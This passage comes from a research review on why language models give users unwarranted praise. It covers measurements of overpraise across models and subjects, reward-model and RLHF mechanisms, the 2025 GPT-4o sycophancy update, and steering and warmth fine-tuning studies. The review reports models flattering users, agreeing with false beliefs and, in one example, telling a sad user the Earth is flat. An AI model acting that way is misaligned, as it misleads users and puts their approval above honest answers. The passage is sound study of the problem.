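|---|---|---|
| Excess-praise score | 0.919 | 0.843 |
| Observed praise alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
| Earlier measures of social sycophancy | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.700 | 0.699 |

The comparison is not quite fair to the GPT-5.4 judge, which was given the whole conversation and a marking guide but had to estimate how good the user's contribution was. The excess-praise score took this value, V, from the answer key or the marks of an existing test, and the researchers had fitted the score to the same kind of labels it was then used to predict. Yet observed praise alone, which uses neither V nor E, comfortably outperforms the judge, so most of the gain comes from going through the answer sentence by sentence and rating each compliment. Accounting for how much praise the user deserved brings a smaller but clear improvement,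 which holds up with the teachers' labels.

The exact curve matters little, since other formulas in which warranted praise rises with relative performance and then levels off did almost as well. The score also carries over between models, though unevenly. A score fitted to Claude's answers reached 0.961 on GPT-5.4's, but one fitted to GPT-5.4's answers reached only 0.815 on Claude's.

Of the three parts of the earlier measures of social sycophancy, only indirectness was useful for sorting the answers. Emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing did no better than chance. This is good evidence that a study of affirmation can't substitute for a study of unwarranted praise.

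The annotators agreed only partly on what counts as excessive praise. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers reached 0.74 with each other, the two teachers reached 0.58, and pairs of one teacher and one researcher averaged 0.45. People share some idea of excessive praise, but the score reflects the researchers' threshold. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest refitting the score for other settings, since a tutor for small children might reasonably praise more than an adviser to professionals. The annotators judged only whether the praise was too much, so a high score doesn't show that the praise affected anyone.

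### How much of the praise is excessive

Vennemeyer and colleagues used the fitted score to test four models on 13,200 short exchanges each. In each exchange, a fictional user with a known background offered a piece of moral reasoning, a supposedly profound statement, or an answer to a maths, chemistry or economics question. Half of the users' messages ended with "What do you think?"

| Model | Answers with any praise | Answers with unwarranted praise | Without "What do you think?" | With "What do you think?" |
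|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Dividing the third column by the second gives a rough estimate of how much of the praise is unearned. About one in six of Claude's praising answers went too far, as did more than one in three of DeepSeek's. The share of real compliments that went too far is probably higher, because "any praise" includes a bare "That's correct".

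GPT-5.4's overall rate of 15.1% doesn't match the last two columns of its row. The two kinds of message were equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of those columns, which is about 11%. For the other three models, the overall rate is within a tenth of a point of the average. The results by subject suggest that GPT-5.4's overall rate is right and one of the other two figures is wrong. Moral reasoning made up 2,400 of the 13,200 exchanges, so GPT-5.4's rate of 53.9% on that subject would add nearly 10 points to its overall rate. An overall rate of 11% would leave almost nothing for the profound-sounding statements, where human annotators found excessive praise in about a quarter of the answers they checked.

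GPT-5.4 and Claude cannot be ranked reliably until the discrepancy is resolved. The annotators' own labels put them at 17.0% and 18.6%, each with a margin of error of more than three points. The gap between these two models and the other pair is much larger and holds under either reading.

The rate of unwarranted praise depends more on the subject than on the model. Claude gave unwarranted praise in 41.9% of its answers on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. DeepSeek's rate on moral reasoning was 67.7%. In one exchange, a teacher offered the statement "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Claude said it had "a poetic, contemplative quality". Models seldom praised wrong chemistry answers effusively, since they can check whether those answers are right. It is easier to call a moral argument strong because there is no answer key to check it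 against.

The method may exaggerate the contrast. Because P adds up every compliment, a long discussion of an argument has more chances to exceed the limit than a reply confirming a multiple-choice option. Human annotators, who judged each answer as a whole, found a smaller gap for Claude, with excessive praise in 29.6% of answers on moral reasoning, 5.7% on chemistry and 3.8% on economics. They also found it in 17.0% of Claude's answers to school maths problems, so excessive praise isn't limited to questions without a right answer.

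The researchers sorted praise by its target, which was mostly the outcome, and by the quality being praised. Praise for insight (depth, originality or nuance) was the most common kind, appearing in 19.5–44.0% of answers depending on the model, and was also the most likely to be excessive. Praise for completing a task correctly was deserved much more often. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates, because the rates of excess for insight praise run as high as 43%, above the overall rate of every model in the study.

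Models adjusted their praise only slightly to the user's ability. On questions with right answers, Claude praised about 68% of the least able users and 51% of the most able, while GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 55% and 60% across all levels. In the social subjects, the rates were high at every level of ability.

Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the exchanges into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rises from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while observed praise stays between 0.43 and 1.87. The pattern is similar for the other models, and DeepSeek's observed praise ranges from 1.29 to 3.06.

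The 200-fold figure needs careful interpretation. It adds warranted praise across the three types, each with a ceiling of about 3.2, and 8.12 is equivalent to eight sentences of the strongest possible praise in one short answer. Nobody would want that much, even for a child's astonishing success. The formula can produce such a number because of how the researchers fitted it. Once warranted praise exceeds observed praise, the excess is zero, and raising warranted praise further changes nothing, so the annotators' labels provide very little information about how high the top of the curve should be.

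GPT-5.4 gave contributions that deserved practically no praise about a quarter as much praise as it gave the best ones. For DeepSeek, the figure was over 40%. The models distinguished good work from bad only weakly, and a reader would learn little about the quality of a contribution from DeepSeek's compliments.

Adding "What do you think?" raised the rate of unwarranted praise for all four models, and nearly doubled it for Qwen. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that models may take the question as a request for reassurance. A simpler explanation is that asking for an opinion brings more evaluation of every kind, some of it too generous. That can't fully explain the result for Claude, which praised slightly less often when asked but still overpraised more often.

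### Real users and bare questions

All the users in these tests were fictional, and the rate of unwarranted praise depended on how they revealed their backgrounds. Some stated who they were ("I am a math professor"), while others revealed it over a few turns of conversation. Qwen gave unwarranted praise to 36.2% of the first group and 21.9% of the second. GPT-5.4 also overpraised less when the background was implied, but Claude and DeepSeek overpraised more. Real people rarely introduce themselves with a job title, so the rates for them could be higher or lower.

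Expected ability is also an estimate, which the researchers got from GPT-5.4. For a maths professor answering economics questions, the model estimated 0.72 from the job title and 0.22 from the conversation. When the professor answers correctly, the warranted praise of each type is about 1.5 under the higher estimate and 2.8 under the lower, so praise that is fair under the lower estimate could be flattery under the higher one.

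In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed 17,930 turns of conversation between GPT-4o and 185 people who were using it to think through their careers over four days. Human coders labelled a sample, and the researchers checked language models against those labels before using the models to label the rest. GPT-4o had instructions not to flatter, but it praised people in half of its turns. It did follow rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length.

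The audit by Nepal and colleagues shows that a model can praise real people very often even when instructed not to flatter them. They did not rate how much praise each message deserved, so the audit doesn't show how much of it was unwarranted, though some was surely fair.

The excess-praise score can't rate an answer to someone who only asks how to bleed a radiator, because a bare question supplies no V. Researchers could still use the first step to measure how much praise how-to answers contain, which would improve on searching for "great question". None of these studies reports that measurement. To say how much of the praise was excessive, researchers would have to choose W themselves, and setting it to zero would make every "Great question" unwarranted by definition.

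## Where the habit comes from: raters, reward models, chosen personality or the user's wording

Language models' habit of praising their readers has four common explanations. Raters, the people who compare answers during training, may slightly prefer praise, and training may turn that preference into a habit. Reward models, the programs that stand in for raters, may reward praise more than people would. Developers may choose praise as part of a model's personality. Or the user's wording may invite it, since a message that ends "Does this look all right?" resembles a request for reassurance.

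Several of these could be true of the same model, but each predicts something that researchers can check.

| Explanation | What one should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Raters | People choose the praising version of an otherwise identical answer more than half the time, and praise increases during preference training |
| Reward models and model judges | Automatic scorers choose the praising version more often than people do |
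| Chosen personality | Praise appears once the model has learned from example answers, and changes when the developer wants a different tone |
| The user's wording | The same model praises the same contribution more or less, depending on how the user asks |

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model links those choices to scores:

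> P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ, which is also used in the excess-praise score, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose two answers to the radiator question are identical except that one opens with "Great question!", which adds 0.2 to its score. Since σ(0.2) is 0.55, raters choose the praising answer 55% of the time, a preference so slight that a rater would hardly notice having it.

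Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. If k is the weight of the penalty, the ideal balance between score and penalty gives each answer

> new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/k)

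For two answers that differ only in the compliment, everything else cancels:

> new odds of praise = old odds × e^(0.2/k)

With k = 0.05, the exponent is 4, and e⁴ is about 55. A model that used to write one praising opening for every 20 plain ones would now write about 2.7 praising openings for every plain one.

| Weight of the penalty, k | Odds of praise multiply by | Share of answers that open with praise |
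|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 5% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 73% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is general. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that this kind of training makes a behaviour more common whenever it correlates with high scores among the answers the model already gives. They apply the result to agreement with false claims, but it holds for any detectable feature of an answer, including praise. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Real training has neither, so the table shows only how strong the effect could be.

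By the same formula, preference training amplifies habits but doesn't create them, because odds of zero stay at zero however large the multiplier. The model must already write "Great question" sometimes, and that initial tendency must come from something other than the raters. Training can also nearly eliminate the phrase. If the phrase lowers the score by 0.2, its odds fall from 1 to 20 to about 1 to 1,100.

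Praise can win most comparisons and still have a negative average effect on the scores, because a few compliments that readers really dislike can cancel out many that they mildly enjoy. Suppose praise wins 55% of the votes on each of nine pairs of answers, but only 10% on a tenth pair, where the compliment is too gushing. Praise has then won nine of the ten pairs and just over half of all votes. But on the scale of the scores, each win adds about 0.2 and the single loss subtracts about 2.2, so the average effect is slightly negative.

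### What raters and users reward

The rater explanation gets much of its influence from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed people's choices between answers. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. This is evidence of a preference for agreement, not necessarily for praise, since an answer can match a user's beliefs without complimenting them.

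Shapira and colleagues checked whether reward models had picked up the same preference. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, but favoured the corrections on most. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With more replies to choose from, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others, which is good evidence that the scores drive agreement.

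The best-known case from a real product is the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

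OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about the change in its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it either. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

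The episode fits the rater explanation well, since OpenAI used a signal of users' approval in training and the resulting model flattered them. But OpenAI changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. It has not described an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so its diagnosis is an informed judgement. OpenAI also does not separate praise from the validation and encouragement that came with it.

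*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives another reason to suspect approval buttons as a source of the habit. It describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Over ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate. Even so, the paper advises against using this score alone because it mainly captures positive tone, which includes compliments but also cheerful writing that praises no one.

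Users who press a thumbs-up button may also favour praise more than hired raters do, because the praise is addressed to them, while hired raters often read praise addressed to somebody else. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that training will produce more agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share any mistake in it. They have not tested this, and nobody appears to have tested the idea about praise either.

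### When the scorer is a program

Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to testing whether automatic scorers rate flattery more highly than people do. They had GPT-4o answer 100 opinionated questions, rewrite each answer to be more agreeable, and then rewrite that version to remove the agreeable language. They compared the two rewrites because any side effects of rewriting should be similar in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

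The model judges mentioned earlier (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) strongly favoured the flattering version, while people were split about evenly. The four reward models in the study chose it slightly less often than people did, so this test gives no evidence that they overvalue flattery. They clearly overvalued other surface features, choosing the longer of two answers 60% of the time, against 34% for people, and the one with more jargon 48% of the time, against 21%.

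The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, but they couldn't be expected to match it closely, because the human judges agreed with one another only about as often as chance would predict. On a measure that counts a unanimous verdict as 100% and a two-to-one split as 67%, the judges averaged 74.1%, while three people tossing coins would average 75%.

The human result is also a problem for the rater explanation, because the study is too small to show whether raters favor or disfavor flattery. With about 100 pairs, the margin of error around 50% is roughly ten points either way. People's true rate of choosing the flattering version could therefore be 55%, which would make flattery 55 times as likely in the example above, or 45%, which would make it 1/55 as likely.

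It also doesn't isolate praise. GPT-4o wrote the flattering version under instructions to agree more with users, validate their perspective and mirror their language. In the published example about exercise, the rewrite tells users they are "absolutely right to ask" and calls the question insightful, so it contains both affirmation and praise. A judge that chose such answers might have been responding to any of these features. To isolate praise, researchers could add only "Great question!" to half of a set of how-to answers and have people, reward models and model judges choose between the versions.

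If model judges favour praise, they could contribute heavily to the habit, because developers use them to create training data. For OLMo 3, a family of open models, GPT-4.1 helped to pick the better and worse answers in about half of the preference pairs. A judge that chooses the praising answer 80% of the time acts as if praise added 1.4 points of reward, seven times the bonus in the example above. In that case the habit would come from models' preferences, and surveys of what people like would do little to explain it.

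### Example answers or preference training?

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, which lets researchers see when a behaviour appears. Praise should increase during preference training if raters or reward models are responsible, and should already be present before that stage if it comes from the example answers used in fine-tuning.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared the training stages of three open models. One test used subjective statements and requests for personal advice, and measured how often the model validated the user's emotions, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing. The table gives the average of these measures.

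| Model | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Nearly all of the increase occurred by the end of fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training raised the figure for only one model, by four points. Emotional validation and indirectness jumped during fine-tuning in all three models, while acceptance of the user's framing was common from the start. Yang and colleagues conclude that the data that developers select may contribute more to sycophancy than human preferences do.

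That conclusion is less certain than the numbers, because powerful models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizeable share of the example answers. Raters' liking for validation could have shaped those earlier models and then reached the new ones through the examples. The researchers could not trace this because the earlier models' developers have not published their methods in detail.

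Other researchers found the opposite pattern for agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 7B multiple-choice questions and then told it that its correct answer was wrong. The model gave up 12% of its correct answers after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

In half of the preference data for this model, all the "better" answers came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and all the "worse" ones from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with no people or judges involved. The large model happened to give in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained only on these pairs, the new model abandoned 35% of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Because only the labels changed, this is strong causal evidence that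 preference training can teach a model to agree with users.

Almost none of the training data looked like sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples were conversations of more than one turn, and users corrected a fact in only 11 of those, usually to ask for something the model had missed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) similarly reports that a model judge found little sycophancy in the OLMo 3 preference data, and that removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly. The new model seems to have learned from a small difference between the two writers that is present throughout the dataset.

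Praise might spread in the same way. If the model that writes the "better" answers is more effusive in general, a new model could learn to praise from pairs in which neither answer contains a compliment. Then deleting every "Great question" from the training data would not be enough to remove the habit. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would be easy to test with the same swap of labels.

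The two groups reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Yang and colleagues also tested whether OLMo 3 7B would abandon correct answers, and found only a small rise during preference training, from 60.5% to 63.8%. They used maths and medical questions and raised four increasingly strong objections, while Blank and colleagues objected once, in one of 11 wordings. Under the heavier pressure, the model already gave way most of the time before preference training, which left less room for an increase.

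In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release, and found two kinds of agreement with different origins. Even a model that has only been pretrained moves towards an answer suggested in the question, and it moves further when the suggestion comes from a professor than from an unreliable source. At that stage, models rarely abandon an answer just because a user objects, but this behaviour appears in every version with later training. Studies may therefore trace sycophancy to different training stages depending on which kind they measure.

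These results are a poor guide to praise, because none of the studies counted compliments and agreement alone has more than one origin. Measures of emotional validation and similar behaviour can't replace a measure of praise either, since they identified excessive compliments less accurately than a simple measure of praise did. No published study appears to track praise through the training of an open model. The first step of the excess-praise score, which only finds and rates compliments, would make such a study possible.

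### A manner the developer chose

Developers also decide how they want a model to sound. The clearest decision about praise came in August 2025, when OpenAI added touches such as "Good question" to GPT-5 after many users complained that the new model, which had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, was cold and formal.

In this case the developer openly added praise, so explaining why GPT-5 began to say "Good question" more often doesn't require a theory of reward models. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering model only four months earlier, so it evidently saw praise as something it could adjust and was looking for an acceptable level. But the announcement didn't include a count of compliments before and after the change, and the main outside evidence is the forum complaint described earlier.

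Users had complained that the model was cold, and OpenAI chose compliments as one way to make it warmer. A model can be warmer without praising anyone, so the decision doesn't show that users wanted compliments. Users' preferences and the company's taste both contributed.

A developer's choice of personality would also help explain why models differ so much. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave unwarranted praise almost three times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues. But the two companies also use different data, raters and reward models, so the gap fits the other explanations as well. An operator's instructions seem to explain only part of the habit. GPT-4o kept praising people in the audit by Nepal and colleagues despite instructions not to flatter them, so its habit must have come mostly from training.

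Developers may not have chosen every part of a model's personality. Teachers say "good question", customer-service staff thank people for getting in touch, and self-help books tell readers that they have already taken the first step. A model that learns to play a helpful assistant might pick up such phrases along with the role. Marks and colleagues propose that later training draws out one of the characters a model has learned to simulate, which makes this plausible because many helpful characters in human writing are encouraging.

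Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, present evidence for a related idea, that models treat users as people treat one another. They asked people what kind of support someone asking a given question would want, and varied whether the question was for a person or an AI. When the wording hinted at a need for reassurance, 94% of responses named emotional support or encouragement if the question was for a person, compared with 58% if it was for an AI. Models gave high estimates of how much users wanted validation, closer to what people expect from one another than from an AI. The researchers attribute this to training on conversations between people.

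The survey shows a mismatch but not its cause, because nobody in the study compared models trained with and without human conversation. More than half of the responses also named emotional support or encouragement when the question was for an AI, so the models were exaggerating a real expectation.

The comparisons of training stages don't settle where the habit comes from either. Yang and colleagues found the least emotional validation in models that had only been pretrained, and Reinhart and colleagues found that such models stay close to human style. So imitating ordinary web text doesn't seem to be enough to produce the habit. But Yang and colleagues questioned these models in a plain question-and-answer format, which wouldn't necessarily prompt them to write like a teacher. The same models might praise freely if given a transcript of a maths lesson to continue.

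The example answers used in training may be one source of the habit. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly different training texts activated it. Texts built around personas tended to score highest, along with words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while dry, factual texts scored lowest. So the models' internal activity for friendly character writing partly resembles their activity for agreement. However, the researchers did not retrain the models without the friendly texts, and they built the measure from opinion questions that contain no praise.

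Models may copy their praise from teachers, customer service or self-help writing, but this is only a suggestion so far. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model on tutoring transcripts with and without the teachers' compliments, then counting the praise in each copy's answers to unrelated questions.

### What the user's wording adds

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's assumptions about the user affect its answers. They asked models to describe what the writer of a message probably wanted. For messages about personal conflicts and dilemmas, the descriptions' most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". For a more general collection of chats, the descriptions were mostly about creative writing.

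They then found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that matched particular assumptions about the user, such as "this user is seeking emotional support". Adding or subtracting a direction while the model wrote its answer strengthened or weakened the matching assumption. Strengthening the assumptions about support and validation made the answers more validating, and weakening them made the answers less validating. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information also made answers less validating. The effect on factual questions was weak and inconsistent.

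This evidence is causal, but it concerns affirmation, and its interpretation is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that the directions might capture language that tends to accompany an assumption, such as emotional vocabulary. Contrary to their prediction, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the answers more evasive, perhaps because answers written to sound objective avoid giving an opinion.

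In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) varied only the user's wording. He gave 106 models 20 everyday decisions, such as what to call a cat, and let them answer only yes or no. He asked each model about both options so that its own preference between them would cancel out. When the user asked neutrally, "Is Luna the better choice?", the models said yes 48% of the time on average.

| What the user wrote instead | Average change in "yes" |
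|---|---|
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | −7 points |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | +20 points |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | +24 points |

Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more with a tentative user than with a confident one. The effect of "right?" depended on the age of the model. The word slightly increased agreement from GPT-3.5 Turbo (+4 points) but greatly reduced it from the recent GPT-6.1 Sol (−28). Among Anthropic's models, the effect went from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The trend depends partly on the wording of the neutral question, and it disappears when the user asks "Should I go with Luna?"

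Both "right?" and "I've settled on Luna" reveal that the user prefers Luna, but the newer models resist the first and go along with the second. These results don't fit well with the idea that models work out what the user wants and supply it. Parikh concludes that they respond to the form of the sentence. One possible reason is that developers have trained recent models not to give in to leading questions, but the study can't confirm this. Open models showed no such resistance at any stage of training. After pretraining, however, they began to agree more with "maybe?" than with "right?", so even the response to wording depends on how a model was trained.

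Parikh's experiment doesn't measure praise directly, because a yes-or-no answer can't include a compliment. Direct evidence comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that adding "What do you think?" raised the rate of unwarranted praise in all four models they tested. The user's background and contribution stayed the same, so the added question must have caused the increase.

Wording can't explain the whole habit, though, because all four models also gave unwarranted praise when the user didn't ask for the models' opinion. A plain question about a radiator contains no draft, opinion or sign that the user wants reassurance, so if wording were the main cause, the answer should contain very little praise. We don't know whether it does, because nobody has measured how the phrasing of a how-to question changes the number of compliments in the answer.

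### Which explanations have evidence about praise itself

| Explanation | Evidence about praise | Evidence about agreement or affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | The GPT-4o update, in which several things changed at once | Raters favour answers that match the user's beliefs; choosing answers by reward score changes how often a model agrees |
| Reward models and model judges | Model judges favour rewrites that mix praise with agreement; reward models don't | Swapping the labels on machine-written preference pairs nearly removes agreement |
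| Chosen personality | OpenAI said that it added "Good question" to GPT-5 | Affirmation jumps when models learn from example answers |
| The user's wording | Adding "What do you think?" increases unwarranted praise | Small changes of wording alter how often models agree; changing a model's assumptions alters how much it affirms |

The user's wording is the only one of the four explanations with controlled evidence of an effect on praise itself, and it better explains why praise varies between messages than why praise is the default. The evidence for chosen personality is a developer's public statement, which is good evidence about one change to one product. Experiments on raters and reward models are often more rigorous, but they measure agreement, or a mixture of agreement and praise.

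The explanations are also more compatible than their supporters suggest. Preference training can only amplify praise that a model already writes, and the model likely first learns that praise from example answers. Raters, judges or approval buttons could then make it more frequent, and a developer who dislikes the result can change it. This order of events is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require counts of praise at each stage, which don't yet exist.

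## Whether praise can be separated from agreement and error

Any model can write "Great question" and then answer correctly. The dispute is whether developers can make a model friendlier without also making it more deferential. If they can, a polite model can be as accurate as a blunt one, and the amount of praise is mostly a matter of taste. Otherwise, a change of tone may also change a model's medical advice, and developers should test for that as they would for any other safety risk. OpenAI assumed that tone and agreement are separable when it added "Good question" to GPT-5 and reported no rise in sycophancy.

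### A direction for praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for separate traces of praise and agreement inside models. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that point. The researchers used their arithmetic and factual items, in which the user's claim was either right or wrong and the answer either did or did not contain praise. The user was a professor at the California Institute of Technology, so that calling them "brilliant" for subtracting 12 from 18 would be clearly undeserved. Some answers contained lukewarm remarks such as "That's a passable question", so that the method would detect praise rather than any comment about the user.

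For each behaviour, they took the average internal state over answers that showed it and subtracted the average over answers that didn't:

> w = average state with the behaviour − average state without it

The result, called a difference-in-means direction, points from internal states without the behaviour to those with it. Real internal states contain thousands of numbers, but a made-up example with two is enough to show the method.

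| Answer contains | Internal state |
|---|---|
| Praise and agreement | (3, 2) |
| Praise only | (3, 0) |
| Agreement only | (1, 2) |
| Neither | (1, 0) |

The average state is (3, 1) with praise and (1, 1) without it, so the direction for praise is the difference, (2, 0). The same subtraction for agreement gives (0, 2). The two directions are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change the position along the other.

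The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In the main model, Qwen3-30B, the direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 in every layer with both the direction for agreeing with a right claim and the direction for agreeing with a wrong one. Those two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, and separated only later. The researchers found the same pattern in four other models, which had 4 to 70 billion parameters.

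A low cosine between the praise and agreement directions is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The balanced design also removes any link between praise and agreement that exists in ordinary text. A low cosine therefore shows that a model can represent the two separately, but not that it uses them separately when it writes.

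### Changing one without the other

Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore turned to steering, the method by which Cheng and colleagues strengthened or weakened a model's assumptions about the user. It adds a multiple of the direction to the internal state while the model is running:

> new state = old state + α · w

If praise and agreement depended on the same mechanism, changing one would also change the other. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

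| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Agreement with wrong claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | Agreement with wrong claims | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement with wrong claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |

The two Qwen models fit the idea of separate habits very well, but Llama fits it less well. Steering praise moved one of Llama's two kinds of agreement by 7.9 points, slightly more than agreement with wrong claims moved when it was steered directly. However, steering praise was much more powerful in this model, and its effect on agreement was only a fifth as large as its effect on praise, so the two are still largely separate in Llama. Even so, a developer who greatly increased Llama's praise could not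 assume that its agreement would stay the same.

A harder test used questions that people often get wrong and included the user's mistaken belief. Qwen3-30B agreed with the mistake 49.8% of the time. Steering praise either up or down gave a rate of 50.0%, although the paper's selectivity score implies that this steering shifted the measure of praise by about 14 points. Steering agreement moved the rate to 52.7% in one direction and 45.3% in the other.

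These experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about default praise. The researchers measured praise by having the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective and classifying the adjective. A push that turns "capable" into "brilliant" in this test may not make the model open a how-to answer with "Great question". They also wrote all the praise in the examples themselves, deliberately exaggerated it, and did not separate earned from unearned praise. Earned praise may be more closely tied to agreement, because "Well done, that's right" depends on judging the user's answer correct.

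### What happened when models learned to be warm

In a *Nature* study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to change its tone had much wider effects. They took 1,617 conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in the voice of a close, supportive friend. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and Mistral Small on the rewritten conversations. The original and fine-tuned models answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

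The warm models made more mistakes on all four subjects, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The researchers also added sentences to the questions to express a user's mood, attitude towards the model or false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
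| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model responds that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model expresses sympathy and then agrees that the Earth is flat.

Agreement explains only part of the increase in errors, however. The warm models' error rate was about 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief and about 7 points higher when the user claimed nothing, which leaves roughly 4 points for extra agreement. In one example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack, and a warm model replies that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief", although the user had made no claim for it to adopt. Errors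 of this kind matter more for how-to answers, where the reader often has no opinion to agree with.

The paper's summary reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was 7.43 points. The average is lower because it covers all five models on questions with nothing added, while increases above 10 points come from particular models and conditions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the figures for each model. The table shows the increase in errors, averaged over the four subjects.

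| Model | Only the question | False belief | Sadness | Sadness and a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o stays below 10 points in every column, while Qwen 32B comes close to 30 when a sad user states a false belief. Sadness greatly widens the gap for Qwen and both Llamas but narrows it for Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The table broadly supports the claim that warm models make more mistakes, but the claim that they fail sad users is true of only some of them.

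None of these figures isolates praise. The researchers asked for empathy, reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings in the rewrites, but they didn't mention compliments in the instructions or count them in the answers. The study therefore tests warmth mixed with affirmation, and its results extend to praise only if praise has the same effects.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

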